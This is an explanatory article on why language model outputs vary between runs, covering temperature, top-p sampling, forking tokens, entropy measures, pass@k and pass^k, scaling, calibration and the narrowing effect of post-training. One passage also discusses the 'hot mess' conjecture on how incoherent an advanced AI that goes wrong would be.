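# Randomness in language model outputs and how it changes with capability

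## Why does a language model give different answers to the same prompt?

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by computing how likely each possible next piece of text is, picking one by a weighted random draw, and repeating the process with the longer text. Because the draws are random, entering the same prompt into the same system twice can produce different answers. Usually the answers differ only in phrasing, but sometimes they contradict each other. When the model works as an agent, meaning that its output operates tools such as a browser or a code editor, a different draw can lead to a different action.

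A model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change between answers. Only the random draws that select each token differ, and this selection is simple enough to work through by hand.

### One step of generation

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the context, which is the prompt plus any output so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the context is "So long and thanks for" and the probabilities include 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Sampling means choosing the next token at random according to these probabilities, so "all" is chosen about 44% of the time. If it is chosen, it is added to the context, and the model computes new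 probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all", with "the" now at 0.77. This process repeats until the model samples a special token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit. A run is one complete output produced this way.

The probabilities start life as scores. For every token in its vocabulary the network outputs a number, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

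pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, credit the device to work by Ackley and colleagues from 1985. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives these probabilities (rounded, so a row can miss one by a hundredth):

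| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At temperature 1, a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. At 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at 2 only 1.6 times. Raising the temperature makes the model choose something other than the top-ranked token more often, but it never changes the ranking.

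As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token rises towards one. At zero, the model always chooses that token, which is called greedy decoding and should in theory remove all randomness. In practice, some variation remains. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, 11.5% of 980 tasks passed in one of two temperature-zero runs and failed in the other. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, does not guarantee the same response either. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat it.

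### Why developers keep the draw

The classic reason to sample instead of using greedy decoding is that favoring the most probable text can lead to repetition. Holtzman and colleagues showed this with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. One method they used to continue the story was beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable text overall. The output soon fell into a loop that repeated the name of a Mexican university. Such loops persist because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one.

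Sampling from the full distribution failed in the opposite way, by producing gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. Any one of them is unlikely to be sampled, but if the tail as a whole held even 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage would have an 87% chance of including at least one. That token would then stay in the context and affect everything generated after it.

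Their remedy was top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to one. With p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, the first two tokens in the toy vocabulary add up to 0.91, so top-p sampling discards the third and rescales the first two to 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2 the first two add up to only 0.81, so all three stay. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens at every step. This suits some contexts badly, because one token may be enough after "the capital of France is", while hundreds of nouns are reasonable after "she opened the".

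GPT-2 is very old by the standards of the field, and its failures should not be taken to describe current systems, but sampling is still in use. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centred models, evaluates most models with sampling, at the settings their developers recommend. Some models no longer let users choose these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value that a user sends.

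### How a single token can redirect an answer

A random draw between "big" and "large" is usually harmless, but an early draw can constrain the rest of the text because the model computes every later probability from a context that includes its own earlier output. The model can't delete a token, though it can write a correction later.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of who the British head of state is. An answer may begin by stating the current year. If the model samples 2021, the natural continuation ends with Queen Elizabeth, and if it samples 2024, with King Charles. Hardly any uncertainty is left by the time the model reaches the name, so someone who looked only at the probabilities of the final token would conclude that the model was sure of its answer, even though the answer depended on the year sampled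 a sentence earlier.

To find such points, they generated one answer as a base path. At each position they swapped in other tokens that the model was reasonably likely to choose, let it finish the answer many times from there, and recorded how often each final answer came up. A forking token is one at which these proportions change abruptly. They found many in GPT-3.5's answers across seven tasks. In one trivia question, the most common final answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, up to the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. Some forks were in unexpected places, such as a punctuation mark or the choice between "that" and "who".

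*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives a clearer example from school mathematics, in which a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, works through a problem about a birthday party. After the words "There are 4 friends", the model's top choice was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the host. With "invited" in place of the comma, the solution included the host and reached the right answer. The experiment made this switch by intervening on the model's internals, not by a random draw. But "invited" already ranked second or third in the unmodified model, so an ordinary draw could have picked it.

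*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that in two language models, most random choices had little effect on the final answer and a few settled it. The study took 100 multiple-choice questions and generated 200 continuations for each likely alternative at every position (every token for one model, every sentence for the other). The proportions of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, and changed sharply only at a few forking points. Earlier estimates, based on far less data, had looked jumpier. Much of that noise was sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, as in an opinion poll. Both models were small, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and the answers were short, so the results may differ for a system that works on a task for hours.

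### Measuring the spread

The standard measure of unpredictability is entropy. For a single draw it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it is largest if all tokens are equally likely. For the toy vocabulary it comes to 0.44 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at temperature 1 and 1.02 at temperature 2. The exponential of entropy is easier to picture. It gives the number of equally likely options that would be just as unpredictable: about 1.6, 2.3 and 2.8 tokens for the same three temperatures, out of a possible 3.

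A draw can be random and still very lopsided. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100 returned 42 in 78% of the calls. When the prompt explicitly ruled out 42, the most common answer was 37, at 52% of the calls. A request for a coin flip gave heads 85% of the time. That is an entropy of 0.42 nats, equivalent to about one and a half equally likely options, compared with two for a fair coin.

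For a whole output, the entropies of the successive draws add up, each averaged over the texts that could have come before it. Dividing the total by the number of tokens N gives the output entropy per token, and the exponential of that is the branching factor:

B = exp( H(Y₁, …, Y_N | x) / N )

where x is the prompt and Y₁ to Y_N are the tokens of the output. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, who use the measure under this name, explain it with a tree. Every draw is a fork, and every complete output is a leaf. The real tree is irregular, with thick and thin branches. Replace it with a regular one that has the same depth and the same total uncertainty, and B is the number of branches at each fork, so that the tree has B to the power N leaves. A branching factor of 1 means that the model always produces the same text.

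There are too many leaves to enumerate, so the branching factor has to be estimated. Yang and colleagues draw 50 outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they compute the entropy at every step. For long ones, they use the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the drawn tokens, which takes less compute and approaches the same value as the text gets longer. They compute everything after top-p truncation, at p = 0.9 in their main experiments. A branching factor therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings, and figures from different settings can't be compared directly.

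Even a small branching factor can correspond to a large number of possible texts. Over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to 1.2 to the power 100, or about 80 million equally likely texts. Many of these almost certainly give the same answer in different words, but the branching factor doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in meaning.

### Different words and different answers

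In two sets of ten runs, a model might be asked whether 221 is a prime number. The correct answer is no, because 221 is 13 times 17. In the first set, every run is written differently. For example, one tries the small primes in order, another starts from the fact that 15 squared is 225, and another just gives the factors. All ten conclude that the number is not prime. In the second set, every run consists of the same sentence, "Having checked the possible divisors, I can say that the answer is", followed by "no" in six runs and "yes" in four.

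The first set varies more in its text, but the second varies more in its answers. The first contains ten distinct texts, with an entropy of 2.30 nats, while the second contains two, with an entropy of 0.67 nats. Every answer in the first set is the same, so its answer entropy is zero. The two texts in the second set differ only in the word that gives the answer, so its answer entropy is still 0.67 nats, and a person who asked only once would have had a 40% chance of a wrong answer. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among many runs, would have given the right answer for the second set and made no difference to the first.

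A model's answer can therefore vary between runs even when its branching factor is low, or stay the same when it is high. Much confusion about whether a model is "random" comes from treating branching factor and answer stability as the same thing. The same distinction applies to program code. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) contrasts runs that differ in the name of a variable with runs that use different algorithms.

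Telling a change in wording from a change in the answer is easy when the answer is yes or no, but free text requires a way to compare meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. The entropy over the groups is the semantic entropy. In their example of an answer that varies in meaning, a model was given identical instructions and asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. It sometimes gave the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

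Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones better than the entropy of the raw wording did. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.79 and the entropy of the raw wording 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One weakness is that the method depends on a judgement about which answers mean the same thing. In one of their examples, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers, though the difference hardly mattered. A more serious weakness is that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, so the method can't detect the mistake.

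### Success over several attempts

When a task has a checkable outcome, researchers often count how many runs succeed instead of comparing the text. Pass@k, which *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) attributes to Chen and colleagues (2021), is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. It suits work with a reliable checker, such as code that must pass a set of tests, because one good attempt is enough. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, where a company cannot try eight times and keep the best attempt.

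Suppose a task has n runs, of which c succeed, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and both are then averaged over tasks. The fraction in the first line is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain nothing else. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, there are 28 possible pairs. One pair consists of the two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. Fifteen pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. For k = 1 the two measures coincide at 75%, the plain success rate.

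In current systems, pass^k can fall far below the success rate on a single attempt. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models complete an auditor's working papers in 45 tasks, with eight runs per task. The best model passed 69% of single attempts but passed all eight on only 44% of the tasks.

If the model had the same 69% chance of passing each task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 5% of tasks. It actually did so on 44% (20 of the 45), so its chance of success must have differed between tasks. All the variation between runs came from the other 25 tasks, where it passed a little under half of its attempts.

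An average score can conceal this kind of variation. *Jais 3* reports that when its developers ran their own models three times on each benchmark, almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. That stability is reassuring for comparing models, but individual answers can still change between runs. If 100 answers on a 1,000-question benchmark are coin flips, the flips largely cancel, and the total score moves by only about half a point from run to run. Less of the variation cancels on small benchmarks. The most variable one in *Jais 3*, with 100 questions, had a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

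*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over patients' records, splits the share of cases on which all runs agree into the share where every run is correct, which is pass^k, and the share where every run gives the same wrong verdict. A model can become more consistent by increasing either share.

### Base models and post-trained models

All of this applies to any model that generates text token by token, but the probabilities depend heavily on the model's training. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which only continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

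Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, then usually on human judgements of which response is better. They also train reasoning models with rewards for answers that a program can check. Many developers release both versions, as Meta did with Llama-2-13B (base) and Llama-2-13B-Chat (post-trained).

Post-training changes a model's weights, and therefore the scores that go into the softmax. At the same temperature of 1, the versions before and after post-training can differ greatly, with a dozen plausible next tokens in one and hardly more than one in the other. The case for truncated sampling rests on GPT-2, a base model, and few members of the public now use base models. Results about the randomness of base models may not hold for the assistants built on them.

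### The conjecture about intelligence and coherence

Run-to-run variation matters beyond benchmarking because it bears on an argument about the risks of advanced AI. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. Behaviour is coherent, in this sense, if it fits the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. If the conjecture is right, a highly capable AI that goes wrong will probably do so erratically, as in an industrial accident, and there is much less reason to fear a machine that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal.

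Sohl-Dickstein offered two kinds of support for the idea that smarter entities are less coherent. He observed that when language models misbehave, the behaviour is typically sensitive to small details of the prompt's phrasing, "sampling technique, and random seed", which is hard to reconcile with a hidden goal. He also ran a small survey in which five researchers ranked 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, institutions and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked the same entities by coherence. The entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the second group disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein presented the result as a pilot. Repeated sampling allows a firmer test, because anyone can run the same model on the same task a hundred times and count the results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *The Hot Mess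 of AI*, measuring how much of a model's error changes from run to run.

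## Does output become less random as models get larger?

As models get larger, their output becomes less random on facts that smaller models had not learned, such as a date or a chemical symbol. It stays random where many continuations are reasonable, such as the start of a story, because nothing in training pushes the model towards certainty there. The effect of size is clearest in base models, because post-training also changes the probabilities and differs from one model to the next.

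### What a model gains by growing

A base model's loss on each token of human text is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average. If p is the distribution of human text and q the distribution of the model, the average loss splits into two parts:

L = H(p) + D(p ‖ q), with D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

H(p) is the entropy of the text. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. D is zero if the two match and positive otherwise.

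Suppose that after a certain phrase, people write "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. Three models might do as follows (all figures in nats):

| Model's probabilities for tea and coffee | Model's own entropy | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The 90–10 model is the least random and has the highest loss. Further training would make it more random and the 50–50 model less random, until the output of both had an entropy of 0.61, the same as the text.

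In practice the loss falls smoothly as models grow. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the fall with a constant plus a power law:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and L∞, N₀ and α come from the fit. They interpret the constant L∞, the irreducible loss, as the entropy of the data, and the shrinking term as the divergence. For models that generate images of 8 by 8 pixels, the fit was 3.12 + (80/N)^0.24 nats per token. By that formula, the divergence is 0.10 nats for a model with a million parameters and 0.02 for one with a billion, while the constant stays at 3.12. This interpretation assumes that a large enough network could learn the distribution exactly. If it couldn't, part of the constant would come from the network's limits rather than the data.

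For language, the fit had no constant term. The loss fell by about 5% with each doubling of model size, and Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. A pure power law falls toward zero, where text would be perfectly predictable. If people's choice of words is not fully predictable, the curve must level off above zero, but the fit didn't show where.

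The floor also depends on how much context a model can use. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats the entropy of the next token as a property of the text alone, and hypothesises that it falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens, towards a limiting value. In a detective novel, for example, the murderer's name is uncertain on page one but nearly certain by the last chapter. A model that makes better use of the earlier chapters therefore has less uncertainty to reproduce.

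### Ignorance and open questions

A perfect predictor of text would still be random wherever text is. How random depends on the prompt.

Nearly everyone who knows the answer completes "The chemical symbol for tungsten is" with W. A small model might divide its probability among W, T and Tu because it hasn't learned the symbol, and a larger model that has learned it should lose that randomness. With "I flipped a coin and it came up", there is nothing more to learn about the outcome, so a larger model should still divide its probability between heads and tails in the proportions that people write them, which may not be equal.

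Many everyday requests are open in this way. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) sampled 1,000 continuations of "A renowned celebrity is" and found a spread equivalent to 53 equally likely answers. For "A vibrant city in Northern America is", the spread was equivalent to 13, with Toronto at 21% and Vancouver at 20%. A larger model's answers could even be more random than a smaller one's if the smaller model knew of only a few celebrities.

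Some variation on factual questions would remain however large a base model became, because it is trained to predict what people write rather than what is true. If one writer in ten gives the wrong year for a battle, a perfect predictor gives the wrong year in one run out of ten, unless something in the context shows that the writer is careful.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if how often it gives an answer matches how likely that answer is to be correct. For example, among questions where a calibrated model gives its most common answer in about 60% of runs, that answer is correct about 60% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are well calibrated in this sense even when answers are grouped by meaning, although training scores only single tokens.

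The paper connects this result to the loss. If answers with an 80% share were right only 60% of the time, lowering all such shares would reduce the loss, and a well-trained model has few corrections that simple left to make. On factual questions, a calibrated model that knows more also varies less, because if its most common answers are right more often, they must also come up more often. Calibration has no such effect on open questions.

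### Why long outputs drift

All of this concerns the next token after human text. But when a model generates, it continues its own text, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of generated text rose as the text got longer. In one model, it rose from the equivalent of 23.7 equally likely choices per step to 61.2.

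In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) attribute the rise in entropy during generation to the tail of rare tokens, which Holtzman and colleagues had already blamed for GPT-2's gibberish. Many of these are words and phrases the model saw perhaps once in training. After the model samples one, the next distribution is flatter, which makes another odd token more likely. If each step has a small probability r of derailing the text, and derailed text has C nats of extra entropy, the average entropy at step t is higher by roughly r × t × C.

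More training data should reduce r, but slowly. In a simplified model, the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^a, and the chance of drawing an item seen only once in m training examples shrinks as m^(1/a − 1). The measured value of a for program code was 1.5, so ten times the data cuts this chance by about half. For a set of short stories, a was 1.11, and the same increase cuts the chance by only about a fifth.

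They then tested base models from four families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and wrote up to 1,024 more, sampling from the untruncated distribution. As the text went on, the models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own text rose. On prose, the gap between the two shrank roughly as N^−0.05, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger had a gap only about 11% smaller. On code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size roughly halved the gap.

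High entropy in this experiment mostly meant bad text. Among passages by Qwen2.5-14B, one at 0.07 nats per token reproduced an encyclopedia article about an episode of *The Office*, passages near 2.5 nats read well, and one at 7.6 nats was a jumble of symbols. The excess entropy comes from the model's own earlier errors, not from ignorance of a fact or the variety in people's writing, and increasing model size does little to reduce it.

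Truncation removes much of the randomness. With top-p sampling at 0.9, Yang and colleagues saw the branching factor fall in most cases as outputs got longer. Cao and colleagues measured a rise, and the difference is probably due to the low-probability tokens that top-p sampling discards.

### Measurements within model families

The entropy of a model's own text equals its loss on human text plus this gap. As models get larger, the loss falls slowly and the gap on prose barely changes, so entropy per token should also fall slowly. The little direct evidence is consistent with this. On science questions, at temperature 0.6 with top-p sampling, Yang and colleagues report branching factors of 1.35 for a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters and 1.31 for one with 70 billion. The models come from slightly different releases, so the difference may not be due to size. Across their experiments,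 size affected the branching factor much less than post-training did.

The content of the output can become more varied as models get larger. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) sampled stories that begin "Once upon a time" from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. A separate language model labelled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including genre and location, and the paper measured variety by the average entropy of the labels. Among base models, the larger ones produced more varied stories. This is compatible with a lower entropy per token, because the choice of each word in a sentence can be less random even when the stories are set in more places.

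It is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to size. Springer and colleagues also trained three models of their own, with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, which scored 8.24, 8.47 and 8.56. But the larger models also read more text (12, 20 and 50 billion tokens), which could by itself supply more places and characters. The scores of a second set of base models, trained on documents with topic labels inserted, fell from 8.51 to 8.27 and stayed there, so a change in the training data was enough to reverse a trend of this size.

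Wu and Farnia gave models openings of three to five tokens from their own training data, let them add a few more, and compared the results with the real continuations. They scored each set of texts by its effective number of distinguishable outputs. Plain sampling scored 12% lower than the training text, both for an OLMo model of about a billion parameters and for the newer OLMo-3-7B. But this score is an awkward measure of variation between runs. Greedy decoding, which continues a given opening the same way every time, still scored 219 for the smaller model, against 297 for plain sampling, so much of the score must reflect differences between the openings.

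Wu and Farnia's count of country names is easier to interpret. Names in the training continuations were as varied as if 54 countries had appeared equally often, and names in the sampled continuations were as varied as if 42 had. A model that matched the text's probabilities would have come close to 54. Cao and colleagues found too much entropy in generated text, while Wu and Farnia found too little variety. Both findings can be true if the extra entropy comes from malformed text rather than a wider range of subjects.

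There is little evidence on the effect of size alone. The largest base model in any of these experiments has 72 billion parameters, and models in the same family often differ in training data as well as size. Of the four families that Cao and colleagues tested, only Pythia has public training details, and its gap on prose did not shrink with size. The newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families did somewhat better, with exponents around −0.13. Cao and colleagues suspect this is due to cleaner and less diverse text late in pretraining.

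### Larger assistants often give fewer distinct answers

The best-known result on size and diversity, from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the base-model findings. The researchers collected 1,100 prompts that people would answer in many different ways, such as a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die or name an African capital. They sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 from each of 20 models. A classifier counted two answers as distinct if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. It agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs.

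| Family, from smallest to largest model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 5.66, 3.25, 3.03 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B) | 6.74, 5.10, 5.24, 2.49, 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro) | 2.83, 2.81, 2.25 |
| GPT-4o (mini, full) | 2.65, 2.88 |

Randomness clearly declines with model size in Gemma 2. The decline is uneven in Llama 3, whose models come from three separate releases. In GPT-4o, randomness rises slightly. The Gemini and GPT-4o models are ordered by product name because their developers don't publish the sizes.

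Zhang and colleagues wanted to study assistants, so they chose 20 models that had all been through post-training. The table therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training, which may be heavier in larger models or influence them more strongly. Springer and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, and the decline with size appeared only after it. Even then the decline was not universal, since the scores of their own three models were essentially flat after instruction training (6.86, 6.64 and 6.88).

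Some of the variety in small models' output is also of little use. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers of any model in the benchmark, but it scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 2.81 against 3.76, on a measure that also takes quality into account. Quality may also help explain why *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that larger models within a family generally produced more variety in meaning, in both code and prose, with a small loss of variety in wording for prose. The paper attributes the gain to the better quality of larger models' output.

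The most direct way to separate the effect of size from that of instruction training is to hold size fixed. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 120 open-ended prompts, grouping similar answers and measuring the share in the largest group. The median share was 38% for the base model and 97% for the instruction-trained version. An instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 100%, though on only 20 prompts.

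## What does post-training do to the randomness?

Post-training makes most models far less random. Some of this is intended, because reducing wrong answers requires making them less probable. But post-trained models also repeat themselves on questions with many good answers, and researchers disagree about which part of the training causes this.

Developers usually post-train in stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on example responses from people or from other models, known as teachers. If these examples resemble each other more than ordinary text does, a model that matches them will be less random too. The later stages are preference training, which uses judgements of which response is better, and, for reasoning models, reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Both favour responses with a high reward, and a short calculation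 shows how this affects randomness.

### The best distribution for a given reward

Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the model gives response y before training, π(y) the probability afterwards, and r(y) the reward. A model that only maximised its average reward would always give the highest-scoring response. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

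Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence again, and β sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranged, this says that r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. Putting that expression into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

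β ln Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Take three possible answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before training. If only A earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies A's probability by e², about 7.4, and rescales all three. The table adds two other cases (rounded figures):

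| Case | A | B | C | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Reward for A, β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Reward for A, β = 2 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Reward for C, β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1.07 |

A weaker penalty gives a sharper distribution. But a reward doesn't have to reduce entropy, because rewarding an answer that was rare can make the distribution flatter, as the last row shows.

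When only A earns a reward, B and C are tied, so they keep their original ratio of 3 to 2. If every answer to a question is equally good, the optimum is therefore the original distribution, and training should preserve all the variety. But post-trained models don't behave this way when someone asks them for a joke or a random number.

### Why tied answers lose out as well

One explanation is that the rewards aren't really tied. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They point to psychological research in which people like what they have met before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. If the original model's log-probability measures how typical a response is, the reward becomes

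r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

plus noise, where r_true is the real quality of the response and α the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp( r_true(y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the only change is that probabilities are raised to the power γ, which is the same as sampling at temperature 1/γ. With α and β both at 0.5, γ is 2, and the probabilities of the three answers from the example go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With β at 0.1, γ is 6 and the most typical answer gets 95% of the probability, so even a small bias can greatly reduce variety if the penalty is weak.

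To look for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether the response that a base model found more probable also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

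This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they do so by mistake. One of two equally correct responses can be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may well be more probable under a base model. The account also applies only to training on preferences, so it can't explain the variety a model loses earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, which is often the larger loss.

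### How far the branching factor falls

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models at temperature 1. The prompts asked for news articles, stories, answers to exam questions, text that avoids certain words, and continuations of random strings. Post-training reduced the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an output it could drop tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2.

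They then ranked four possible influences: post-training, model size, model generation (Llama-2 or Llama-3) and prompt detail. For each, they averaged over the other three and measured how much the branching factor changed between settings. Post-training accounted for about 80% or more of the combined effect on every task. On exam questions and news, prompt detail and model size came next. On stories and word avoidance, model generation mattered more than size.

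How much post-training reduces randomness depends on the sampling settings. In the test on science questions at temperature 0.6, post-training lowered the smaller Llama model's score only from 1.35 to 1.31 and the larger model's from 1.31 to 1.28. At that temperature, the base models had already lost most of their randomness.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains. An opening such as "Sure" makes the rest of an assistant's reply easy to predict, even for a model that would rarely open that way. To test this, they generated text with a 70-billion-parameter base model, but had a post-trained 8-billion-parameter model supply one word whenever the base model's next-token prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came near the start, and the base model's branching factor fell quickly. The result fits the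 hypothesis, but the smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was most uncertain, so the design itself may account for some of the fall.

### Narrowing within a single output

The branching factor falls as an output gets longer, even in base models and even after a prompt of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue from there. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped at that point and then fell again as the model's own text accumulated. A model therefore seems to become more predictable by continuing its own text. Post-training lowers the initial branching factor and makes the early fall steeper.

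New information can reverse the fall. In another experiment, the prompt gave a model a task, the current situation and half a plan, followed by a message from the environment. In one version, the message said either that a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package had reached corridor B safely, or that a cart was blocking the corridor and the robot's grip was unstable. The branching factor of the model's next step was higher after messages that disrupted the plan, or after random characters, than after messages that confirmed the plan. The increase was largest in lightly post-trained models and close to zero in some of the most heavily post-trained ones.

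Yang and colleagues compared outputs cut to the same length and found that Llama models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, had a lower branching factor than ordinary Llama assistants at every length, including the first tokens. So the amount that reasoning models write before answering can't by itself explain why their output is so predictable.

### Which stage is responsible

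Few developers publish the intermediate models from between post-training stages. The Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo, and Yang and colleagues measured OLMo-2 on story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42% and preference training cut it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, with a 26% cut compared with 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The preference method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which targets the optimum derived above without training a separate reward model.

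In a second set of published models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the figure from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with either DPO or PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that keeps collecting judgements on the model's latest outputs preserved more of the variety.

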